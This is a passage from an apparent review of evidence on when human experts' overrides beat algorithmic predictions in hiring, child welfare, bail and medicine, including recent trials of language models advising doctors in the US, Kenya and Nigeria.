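Employers have selective labels too, because they never find out how rejected applicants would have worked out. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. According to *Who's better at making hiring decisions, job tests or managers?* (2015), the data covered 300,000 hires in jobs such as call centre work and grading standardised tests. The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that did not yet.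 The test increased new employees' average tenure by about 15%.

NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* describes firms whose managers learned whether each applicant scored in the highest, middle or lowest group on a test. The firms encouraged managers to use the results but left the choice to them. Suppose a manager has ten applicants in each group and ten vacancies. If she hires six from the top group and four from the middle one, she has made exceptions, because four applicants with better results were available.

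Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. If managers made exceptions because they had noticed something the test missed, more exceptions should have led to hires who stayed longer. This comparison uses only the people each manager hired, so it doesn't require information about rejected applicants.

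The comparison has weaknesses. An unpleasant workplace might cause top applicants to turn a manager down, so that she makes more exceptions, and might also cause her employees to leave sooner. Comparing similar applicant pools only partly solves this problem. The managers' main duty was to fill vacancies, so some may have passed over a better applicant to hire one who could start on Monday. That choice harms the firm as a failed prediction would, but for a different reason. Mitchell Hoffman's explanation was that people usually overestimate how much they can learn about an applicant.

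Research on doctors has been more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others, who found that most departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, did not reflect measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. Finkelstein and others found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. One possible reason is that doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit.

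### When the score itself was wrong

The test results in the hiring study were correct, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault produced wrong scores. Staff there could override the scores, and they did better than a fully automatic system would have.

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to the county, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, meaning open an investigation. Software scores each child's risk of being reported again and of being removed from home. The worker sees the highest of these scores, the family's records and what the caller said. Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that 92.5% of reports had a score. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the software labelled the report "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

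For a time, the software miscalculated some facts about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, so a family with several past investigations might get a score as if it had none. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, workers could still see the correct information in the county's data systems and took it into account. They opened investigations into some families despite low scores. De-Arteaga and her colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

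Here the workers had an advantage over the formula because they could check the facts that went into it, even if they had no better understanding of families in general. An institution that shows its staff only the final number gives up this protection against errors in the inputs.

De-Arteaga and her colleagues judged whether a score was wrong by comparing it with the score the software should have produced. The workers' decisions were closer to the corrected score than to the faulty one, but this doesn't show whether the workers would have beaten a correctly working formula. For most of the reports the workers closed, nobody can know what an investigation would have found.

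The power to override does not always protect people from a bad tool. US immigration officers use software that advises them whether to detain someone. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that after the software stopped recommending release in June 2017, it recommended detention much more often, but officers overrode that recommendation only slightly more often. Supervisors offset some of that increase by overruling officers who wanted to release people. The officers had as much formal power to disagree as before, so their agreement probably reflected what they thought the agency wanted.

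### What the better judges went by

The bail study offers the most detailed evidence on what separates good overrides from bad ones. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a group that very probably did worse than the tool and a group that might have matched or beaten it. Individual results were too noisy to divide the judges more strictly, so the second group probably includes some who were no better than the tool.

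The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, a law degree, political party and a past as a prosecutor made no detectable difference. Only police work did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The researchers wonder whether officers get used to deciding fast without considering alternatives, but they have no direct evidence for this.

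To find out where the difference came from, the researchers modeled the judges' release decisions, as Goldberg had done with his clinicians' judgments, using only the facts available to both the judges and the tool. The worse judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered was mostly noise. The better judges outperformed the model of theirs, which suggests they had valid intuition beyond the recorded facts. In most earlier studies, the lens model's measure of such intuition was close to zero.

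Much of that additional information was in writing. The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a report that contained the score and facts the tool ignored, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charges. In about 10% of cases, a court officer had also noted an aggravating factor, for example that the defendant was a threat to a witness. The hearings took less than five minutes, and the judges seldom asked questions.

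The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little weight to the aggravating factors, which predicted a good deal. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. They became more likely to jail the next low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic facts such as race, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail.

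An aggravating factor, like the correct family records in Allegheny County, is a specific, recorded fact about the person with an obvious connection to the outcome. Such facts meet several of Meehl's conditions for a broken-leg case, even if they predict much less reliably than a broken leg, whereas a crime by a different defendant meets none of those conditions.

The better judges may also have had better results partly because of the release conditions they set. They more often released people on conditions such as drug treatment or counselling, while the others relied more on money bail, which can keep a harmless person in jail because he is poor. If treatment keeps some defendants out of trouble, part of the better judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release is skill at helping them afterwards. The tool could not provide this help because it recommended only release or detention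 and check-ins with a court officer.

Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to treat white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct more equally.

Courts could try to teach all judges what the better ones do, for example by asking them to consider a defendant's finances before setting bail. Letting only the better judges override the tool would be harder, because even with more than three years of records, the researchers could estimate how many of the 62 judges beat the tool but could not reliably tell which ones.

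## 2022–2026: When an expert can add to an algorithm, in theory

The better bail judges in Angelova's study used facts that the tool did not use, such as a court officer's note that the defendant had threatened a witness. Theorists have recently tried to work out when such facts let an expert improve on a formula, and how to test whether an expert has such facts. Recht argues that the way we score predictions nearly determines whether the expert or the formula does better, and his argument shows what an expert would need to beat the formula.

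### Why the group's rate is the best prediction

When we score predictions by hit rate, Recht's best rule predicts the most common outcome in each group of people with identical machine-readable records. His argument also covers predictions that are probabilities, for which a common score is the squared error, also called the Brier score. We code the outcome as 1 if a patient relapses and 0 if not, subtract the predicted probability p, and square the difference, so a lower score is better. If a share q of the patients with identical records relapse, and all of them get the same prediction, their average score is

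q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the prediction. The term before it is zero only when p equals q, so the best prediction for the group is its relapse rate.

Suppose a clinic's records divide 100 patients into 60 with a relapse rate of 20% and 40 with a rate of 70%. One psychiatrist exaggerates the difference and predicts 10% for the first group and 90% for the second. Another is right on average, but her predictions for identical records vary at random by ten percentage points in either direction.

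| Predictor | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group rates, 20% and 70% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.180 |
| Psychiatrist who exaggerates | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.202 |
| Psychiatrist who varies | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.190 |

The first psychiatrist loses because of bias and the second because of noise. Nobody who has only these records can expect to score below 0.18.

### Where the argument stops

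The best-scoring rule in this example is an ideal one that already has the right rates, but a real formula has to estimate them from past cases. Estimation errors add q(1 − q)/n to the formula's average score if it has n past cases for each group. With five past cases per group, the clinic's formula would average 0.216 and score worse than the psychiatrist who exaggerates. It would need nine per group to score better than she does.

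It becomes hard to get nine cases per group as facts are added, because the number of groups grows quickly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 emergency patients by nine facts and got 669 groups, or about four patients in each. A formula's builder therefore has to simplify, for example by assuming that each fact adds the same number of points regardless of the others, and the formula can be wrong where that assumption is wrong.

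A formula can also go out of date. If the relapse rate in the group of 60 rises to 40% and the formula still predicts 20%, it scores 0.28 for that group, while a psychiatrist who notices the change and predicts 35% scores 0.24. The expert keeps this advantage only until someone updates the formula. Recht acknowledges that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades.

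Finally, the argument assumes a fixed list of recorded facts, and a broken-leg fact is by definition not on it. Suppose a nurse knows that six of the 60 patients have stopped taking their medicine. Five of these six relapse, compared with seven of the other 54. Predicting 83% for the six and 13% for the 54 lowers the average score for all 100 patients from 0.18 to 0.153. The nurse beats the ideal rule without contradicting Recht's derivation, because she was not limited to the records.

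Recht also warns, drawing on Gary Klein's work, that practitioners who keep deferring to software lose their expertise, and that following rules all day makes people complacent. Like Meehl, he leaves open-ended questions to clinicians. He also argues that doctors and court judges often consider benefits that the average score doesn't record. This is a reason to question the score, but it isn't evidence that experts predict better. If a court cares whether a defendant keeps his job, it can include lost jobs in the score, so the argument for the formula fails only for benefits that nobody can record.

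### Less accurate but better informed

Comparing an expert's accuracy with a formula's doesn't show whether the expert knows something that isn't in the data. Suppose a product's sales rise or fall by 10 with the season, which the formula accounts for, and by another 2 for a reason only the manager knows. The manager forecasts sales by adding one point for each good sign and subtracting one for each bad sign.

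| Season | Manager's private sign | Sales | Formula | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | +12 | +10 | +2 |
| Good | Bad | +8 | +10 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | −8 | −10 | 0 |
| Bad | Bad | −12 | −10 | −2 |

The formula always misses by 2, while the manager misses by 8 or 10. But in each season the manager's number is higher when sales are higher, so a formula that used both numbers could predict sales perfectly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of this example and a test that can detect knowledge like the manager's.

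Their test pairs cases that have identical recorded facts and swaps the expert's decisions within each pair. If the expert knows nothing relevant beyond those facts, a swap is as likely to improve the decisions as to make them worse. If the expert does know more, swaps will usually make the decisions worse.

The researchers tried it on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford score rates these patients' risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted admitting a patient as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and sending a patient home as correct if the patient neither died nor came back within 30 days.

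| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of bad outcomes admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The score did at least as well as the doctors. But swapping the doctors' decisions within 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in two. If the doctors had used no information beyond those nine facts, a split this uneven in their favour would happen about once in 18 billion tries.

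The other 956 swaps made no difference, mostly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone, so their extra knowledge showed mainly in the few patients they sent home. The test may also slightly overstate that knowledge, because the study counts a discharge as correct if the patient recovered at home, even if a hospital would have treated that patient urgently.

The test shows that no formula using only these nine facts can replace the doctors' knowledge, but a formula with more facts might. For example, the score leaves out blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A hospital could add them, at least for patients whose medicines it has on record.

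### Cases that no algorithm can tell apart

Identical pairs are rare when records are long, and no two chest X-rays are the same. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for cases that algorithms can't usefully tell apart. They choose a set of algorithms that an institution could realistically use, and divide the cases into groups within which every algorithm's predictions are at most weakly related to the outcome. Then they check whether the expert's predictions are still related to the outcome within those groups.

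If they are, the institution can improve on every algorithm in the set by adjusting the algorithm's prediction within the group according to what the expert says. The researchers prove that this lowers the squared error by at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcomes, apart from a small allowance for imperfect groups. (Covariance is a correlation before dividing by the two standard deviations.) Suppose half of a group of 100 patients are ill, and a doctor calls 50 of them ill and is right about 30. The covariance is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the error must fall by at least 0.01. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25, while predicting 60% for the patients the doctor calls ill and 40% for the others gives 0.24.

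In a medical test, the researchers used eight leading algorithms from a public competition to detect partly or fully collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. Three radiologists did the same task, and the majority opinion of five others served as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But all eight algorithms classified 148 of the X-rays (29.6%) as showing a collapsed lung, so they could not distinguish between these patients. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had a collapsed lung and 42 did not.

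| | Healthy patients recognised | Collapsed lungs missed | Correct out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

All three radiologists had information that the algorithms lacked. Of the patients whom the first radiologist called healthy, 49% had a collapsed lung, compared with 79% of the rest. But letting that radiologist overrule the algorithms would have added only one correct answer, and letting the second do so would have made the results worse. A hospital would gain more by using the radiologist's opinion as another input to the prediction. On these patients, predicting 49% or 79%, depending on the first radiologist's opinion, instead of 72% for everyone lowers the squared error from 0.203 to 0.187.

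The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from how they read the images, not from meeting the patients. A better algorithm might learn to read the images the same way. Other radiologists supplied the correct answers, so some of the apparent knowledge may be habits that radiologists share. At least two of the radiologists showed a similar advantage on two of four other conditions.

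### From extra information to better decisions

Alur, Laine and their colleagues applied the same method to the emergency patients, sorting them into seven groups that simple decision trees, including trees that used the Glasgow-Blatchford score, could not divide any further. In several of these groups, the doctors' decisions still predicted who would have a bad outcome. But on 724 new patients, adding the doctors' decisions lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant.

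The groups were more useful for deciding when to ask a doctor. One policy left a single group to the doctors and made the same decision for everyone within each of the other groups, which automated 86% of the decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients with bad outcomes and 53.6% of the others, while the doctors had admitted 77.0% of the others. If 42% of the new patients had bad outcomes, as in the full sample, the policy would avoid about 100 unnecessary admissions and send home about seven more people who should have stayed. Under clinical guidelines, at least 99% of patients with bad outcomes should be admitted, so the researchers do not recommend the policy. They also compared 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients, so the best results are probably partly due to luck.

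When doctors make the final decision themselves, they need to choose well between their own answer and the algorithm's. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that if the algorithm is more accurate and doctors never reject an answer that both gave, the two together beat the algorithm only if more than half of the overrides are right. This is the same break-even point as in the psychiatrist's overrides, but they also tested it on seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then decided. Their counts give these results:

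| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk on bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the colon | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
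| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Doctors and AI together did better than either alone in three studies, and in all three the doctors were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the four studies where the AI was more accurate, the doctors would have done best to always follow it. The AI was simulated in those four studies and one other, so the results may not carry over to real systems.

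Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages doctors from correcting it. But by their own counts, doctors in the bleeding study stuck to their own answer against the AI 1,059 times and were wrong in 649 of those cases, which suggests they were instead overriding the AI too often.

### Accurate predictions do not choose the treatment

In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2023), the economists Charles Manski and Sheshinski accept the evidence that formulas usually predict better than clinicians, but they deny that it shows doctors should have to follow treatment guidelines. Choosing a treatment requires both the probability of each result and a judgment of how good or bad that result would be for the patient. Manski had made this case in earlier work, and the joint paper applies it to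 Meehl's literature.

Many of the old studies tested only yes-or-no predictions. If a doctor considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, a prediction of "no" means only that she puts the chance of illness at one half or less. This is too vague for most treatment decisions. For example, a US guideline on breast cancer recommends more than routine checks for a woman whose risk over the next five years is above 1.7%. A woman with a 1% risk and a woman with a 4% risk would both get a prediction of "no", and it would probably be right for both, but the guideline recommends the extra checks only for the second.

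The best threshold depends on the harm of treating a healthy patient and the benefit of treating an ill one, and we can calculate it in the same way as the break-even point for overrides. If extra checks do 1 unit of harm to a woman who would have stayed healthy and 58 units of good to one who develops cancer, the threshold is 1/(1 + 58), or 1.7%. Another woman might find the scans and false alarms three times as burdensome, which would raise her threshold to 3/(3 + 58), or 4.9%. If both have a 3% risk, only the first should have the extra checks, however accurate the prediction is.

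A more accurate probability doesn't always lead to a better choice. With a treatment threshold of 1.7%, a doctor who estimates a 10% risk for a woman whose real risk is 3% still recommends the right treatment, while a doctor who estimates 1.5% when the real risk is 1.9% recommends the wrong one, despite being much closer.

The objection is strongest against studies that report only hit rates and weaker against those that report validity coefficients, on which formulas also usually won. A doctor can also take the probability from a formula and ask the patient about the consequences, so the objection counts more against making doctors follow a guideline than against using the formula.

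Doctors may also know things that the guideline ignores. The formula behind the breast cancer guideline counts a woman's close relatives with the disease but doesn't consider how old they were when they developed it. Manski and Sheshinski show that the most a doctor could gain from such facts is the share of patients for whom the facts change the best treatment, multiplied by the average benefit of the change. If the facts change the best treatment for one patient in 20, a doctor who used them perfectly would help that patient, but a doctor who misread them could give the wrong treatment to some of the other 19, for whom the guideline was already right.

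## 2023–2026: Language models as advisers to doctors and as judges themselves

In five of the seven experiments that Campagner and colleagues analysed, researchers simulated the AI's answers. Since 2023, other teams have tested real language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to reply in ordinary prose. A doctor can type in a patient's notes and ask for a diagnosis, even if nobody has built a formula for that complaint. These trials repeat the experiment in which Goldberg's trainees saw his rule's answers. The most complete trials report separate scores for doctors alone, doctors with the model's advice, and the model alone.

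### Fifty doctors and a chatbot

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which tools the doctor had used.

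Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated benefit of using GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

Part of GPT-4's lead may come from the scoring. The graders gave points for each correct finding, and software can fill in an answer form more completely than a doctor with ten minutes per case. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 for its solo runs, while the doctors wrote their own. Goh and colleagues suggest training doctors to write better instructions or building good ones into hospital software, but their trial tested neither.

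### Building the advice into the task

*From Tool to Teammate* (2026) customised GPT-4 to collaborate with doctors on a diagnosis and tested two ways of working with it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports that study's scores as 85% and 82% for doctors working with the AI in these two ways, 75% for doctors with conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone.

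Bentegeac's own trial used GPT-5 and difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, could work through up to ten cases. Those in the AI group first gave their own answer, then saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had produced in advance, and could then revise their answer. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

Doctors without advice were right 37.2% of the time, doctors with advice 57.5% and GPT-5 alone 77.1%. The doctors who got advice were right only 25.4% of the time before seeing it, perhaps because they tried less hard on an answer they knew they could revise, or because they were weaker to begin with. The advice added 20 percentage points compared with the other group's score and 32 compared with the advised doctors' own first answers. The doctors without advice had no other help, so a good reference book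 might have produced some of the same gain.

In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Doctors switched to the right answer in 85 of these cases and missed it in the other 93. Only one of the 69 correct first answers became wrong after a bad suggestion, but GPT-5 probably agreed with many of those 69, so this is weak evidence of how well doctors resist wrong advice.

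The table compares these trials with Leli and Filskov's 1984 study of experienced clinicians. The last column shows the share of the gap between the unaided experts and the adviser that the advice closed. In Goh's trial, for example, it is (76 − 74)/(92 − 74), or 11%.

| Trial | Adviser | How the advice came | Experts alone | With advice | Adviser alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
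| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Doctors asked in a chat | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Customised GPT-4 | Two collaborative methods | 75% | 82%, 85% | 90% | 47%, 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | Fixed suggestion after first answer | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |
| Leli and Filskov | Statistical rule | Rule's result | 58% | 75% | 83% | 68% |

In every row, the experts did worse than their adviser would have done alone, as Goldberg's trainees did. The doctors in Goh's trial differed only in gaining almost nothing from the advice. They had to ask for it, and they closed less of the gap with their adviser than doctors who were given advice as part of the task. Three trials with different cases can't show that having to ask was the reason.

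The radiology experiment *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested different ways of presenting advice to doctors and reports that the format made a large difference. A plain answer raised doctors' accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Training may matter too. Bentegeac and colleagues describe a trial by Qazi and others in which doctors in a lower-middle-income country took a course on using AI and then scored 71.4% with a language model, against 42.6% for those without one.

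In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

### Good suggestions that doctors left out

Doctors must plan treatment as well as diagnose disease. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) scored treatment plans for 100 cases, taken from messages in which a general doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists and other experienced doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test, by how much good or harm each would do. A later version of the paper includes tests from 2026.

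The score, called F1, combines the share of a plan's actions that are appropriate with the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes. Suppose ten actions are appropriate for a case and a doctor recommends six, five of which are appropriate. The two shares are 0.83 and 0.50, and F1 is 2 × 0.83 × 0.50 / (0.83 + 0.50), or about 0.63. Wu and colleagues also gave more weight to errors that could cause severe harm.

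Each of 101 American generalists handled six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. They scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. On average, they exchanged fewer than two messages with GPT-5.4 when they used it.

GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the doctor left out, and doctors sometimes suggested one that GPT-5.4 missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that doctors would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4, if they had included its valuable suggestions. But the calculation adds only the valuable suggestions, which a doctor would first have to identify.

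The AI systems also failed mostly by leaving out needed actions. Across 20 language models and four medical AI tools, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

Language models do not beat doctors at everything. In a small pilot study, *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging*, doctors using scan images correctly judged the spread of cancer to the lymph nodes in 60% of cases, while several language models, including GPT-5, averaged 41%. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a 2026 review of 4,609 studies in which language models outperformed people in only a third of head-to-head comparisons. The models did so less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Many of the models in those studies are now out of date,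 but the newer trials also lack realism, because their written cases come from patients whom somebody has already examined. In a clinic, much of the information comes from the examination.

### A traffic light in Nairobi

Most patients at Penda Health's primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and often work without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officers' notes to GPT-4o as they type. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can ignore, and a red pop-up requires the officer to read a warning before going on. Officers had to click a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

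*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who did not, 39,849 visits in all. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that chance could explain. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

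Three of the Penda staff who worked on that study then joined outside researchers on a randomised trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. Expert reviewers again preferred the notes written with the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

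Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the reduction in the odds after adjusting for the clinic and the officer. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which had 24 patients in the comparison group and 329 in the AI group. Even the adjusted result could easily be due to chance.

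Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. By a standard calculation that ignores differences between clinics and officers, that is enough to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 patients to about 18. Most people with a cough get better whatever the officer does, so even a useful tool can change the failure rate only slightly.

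The trial also recorded what officers did with the red alerts. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 of them and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if they did not fully follow any of the 82 alerts rated poor or neutral, they also did not fully follow at least 723 that the panel approved of. The panel judged officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28% of cases.

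### What doctors on the spot saw

GPT-4o and the panel had only the notes, so an officer who ignored an alert may have seen something in the patient that the notes left out. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two clinics in Nigeria designed to deal with this problem. Twenty-one health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined each patient independently, provided the real treatment, and afterwards judged both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which.

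The health workers said the advice improved care in 95% of visits and changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the doctors found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate for the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advice reduced missing medicines and missing care instructions by a little over two percentage points each.

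University doctors who read the notes for 59 of the patients found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the error rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. The doctors who had examined these patients saw an improvement of less than four points, which was not significant. The disagreement seems to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The university doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the doctors on site may have known that these patients were unlikely to keep up the treatment.

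This is a reason to be cautious about the improved notes in Kenya. A language model can make a plan more consistent with the notes without making it better suited to the patient. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the on-site doctor had recorded, its advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers and the doctors.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third. Its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it, so the health workers could have gained by choosing well. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that moved their plan towards the doctor's.

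Neither field trial had the model treat patients by itself, so the trials cannot show whether experts who get its advice do as well as the model alone. They do suggest that people are poor at deciding which advice to take, as the earlier experiments on overrides found.

### Is a language model a formula?

A language model is fixed software, but it does not automatically count as a formula, because it usually chooses each word partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces this variation. Penda ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1, close to the minimum of zero, and Ben-Michael and colleagues set Llama 3 to give the same answer every time when they tested it on bail cases.

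A language model with its randomness removed is mechanical but not actuarial, because nobody has fitted it to the recorded outcomes of the cases it judges. In that respect it resembles the software in the admissions example that turns an officer's rules of thumb into a program. Like a clinician, it judges a whole file at once, and nobody can read off how much each fact counted.

### The same patient in different words

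A language model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still answer differently when the same patient is described in different words, because it reads the wording itself. Burgess's parole table did not have this problem. It used 21 facts, and once someone had coded them, the wording of the file made no difference. Wu and colleagues had doctors write 1,000 variants of their 100 cases, changing details but not the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants, though medical tools that look up sources before answering lost less accuracy than general-purpose models.

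The instructions given to a model also affect its performance. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging complete answers helped the general-purpose models but made the medical tools worse. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models rated psychiatric symptoms from transcripts of simulated interviews. Giving them symptom definitions lowered their average accuracy slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61. A hospital that rewrites its instructions or replaces GPT-4o with a newer model may get different judgments, so it has to test the system again.

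A formula does not remove this problem completely, because somebody has to code the file. Vold doubted that a second reader would sort Burgess's prisoners into the same social types. The language model codes the file and combines the information in one step, so it is harder to tell which of the two caused a difference.

Some irrelevant details affect people more than models. The Nigerian doctors tended to judge the plan they read first more harshly. When Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 assess the same plans for harm, the order made no difference, but GPT-5 found much more harm than the doctors did.

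*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska et al., 2026) compared 35 doctors and psychologists with seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both groups judged fictional people with conditions such as autism, using questions from Polish disability boards. Some descriptions put negative information first, and others came with photographs of unhappy-looking people. Neither change significantly affected the judgments of the people or the models.

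The judgments were inconsistent in another way. Each judge rated how well a person functioned and decided whether that person needed constant or long-term care, but the ratings had no significant relation to the decisions among either the experts or the models. With only seven models, a real relation could go undetected, and a person can function well in most ways and still need care. Still, a formula that based the decision on the rating would at least have treated people with the same rating alike.

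### Consistency and confidence

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one test, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player guessed the colour of the box. The models nearly always chose the more common colour, while people often did not when the odds were close. Always choosing the more common colour is right more often than sometimes choosing the other, for the reason Recht gave about patients with identical files.

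This behaviour gives formulas their advantage over experts, but it does not show that the models are well calibrated. Li and colleagues fitted an equation to the players' choices, and the results implied that all five models treated likely events as more likely than they were, and did so more than people did. The psychiatrist who predicted 90% for patients with a 70% risk made the same mistake. The evidence is indirect because it comes from bets instead of stated probabilities, and newer models may do better.

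A model's description of itself cannot replace a record of its predictions. The models in Wodziński's study averaged 41 on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, compared with 29 for the experts, but the scores were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were.

Researchers also use language models to grade other people's work, and the choice of grader can affect the result. In the first Kenyan study, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 22% according to GPT-4.1's grades and by 13% according to the doctors' grades. GPT-4.1 may have detected errors that the doctors missed. It may also have favoured notes revised on the advice of GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same company, because the two models share some tendencies.

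### Missing local outcomes

A formula fitted to a clinic's records reflects how common each illness is there, while a language model has to rely on its training and instructions. The Nigerian trial shows how much this difference can matter, because the researchers tested patients for three conditions whether or not the health worker had asked for a test.

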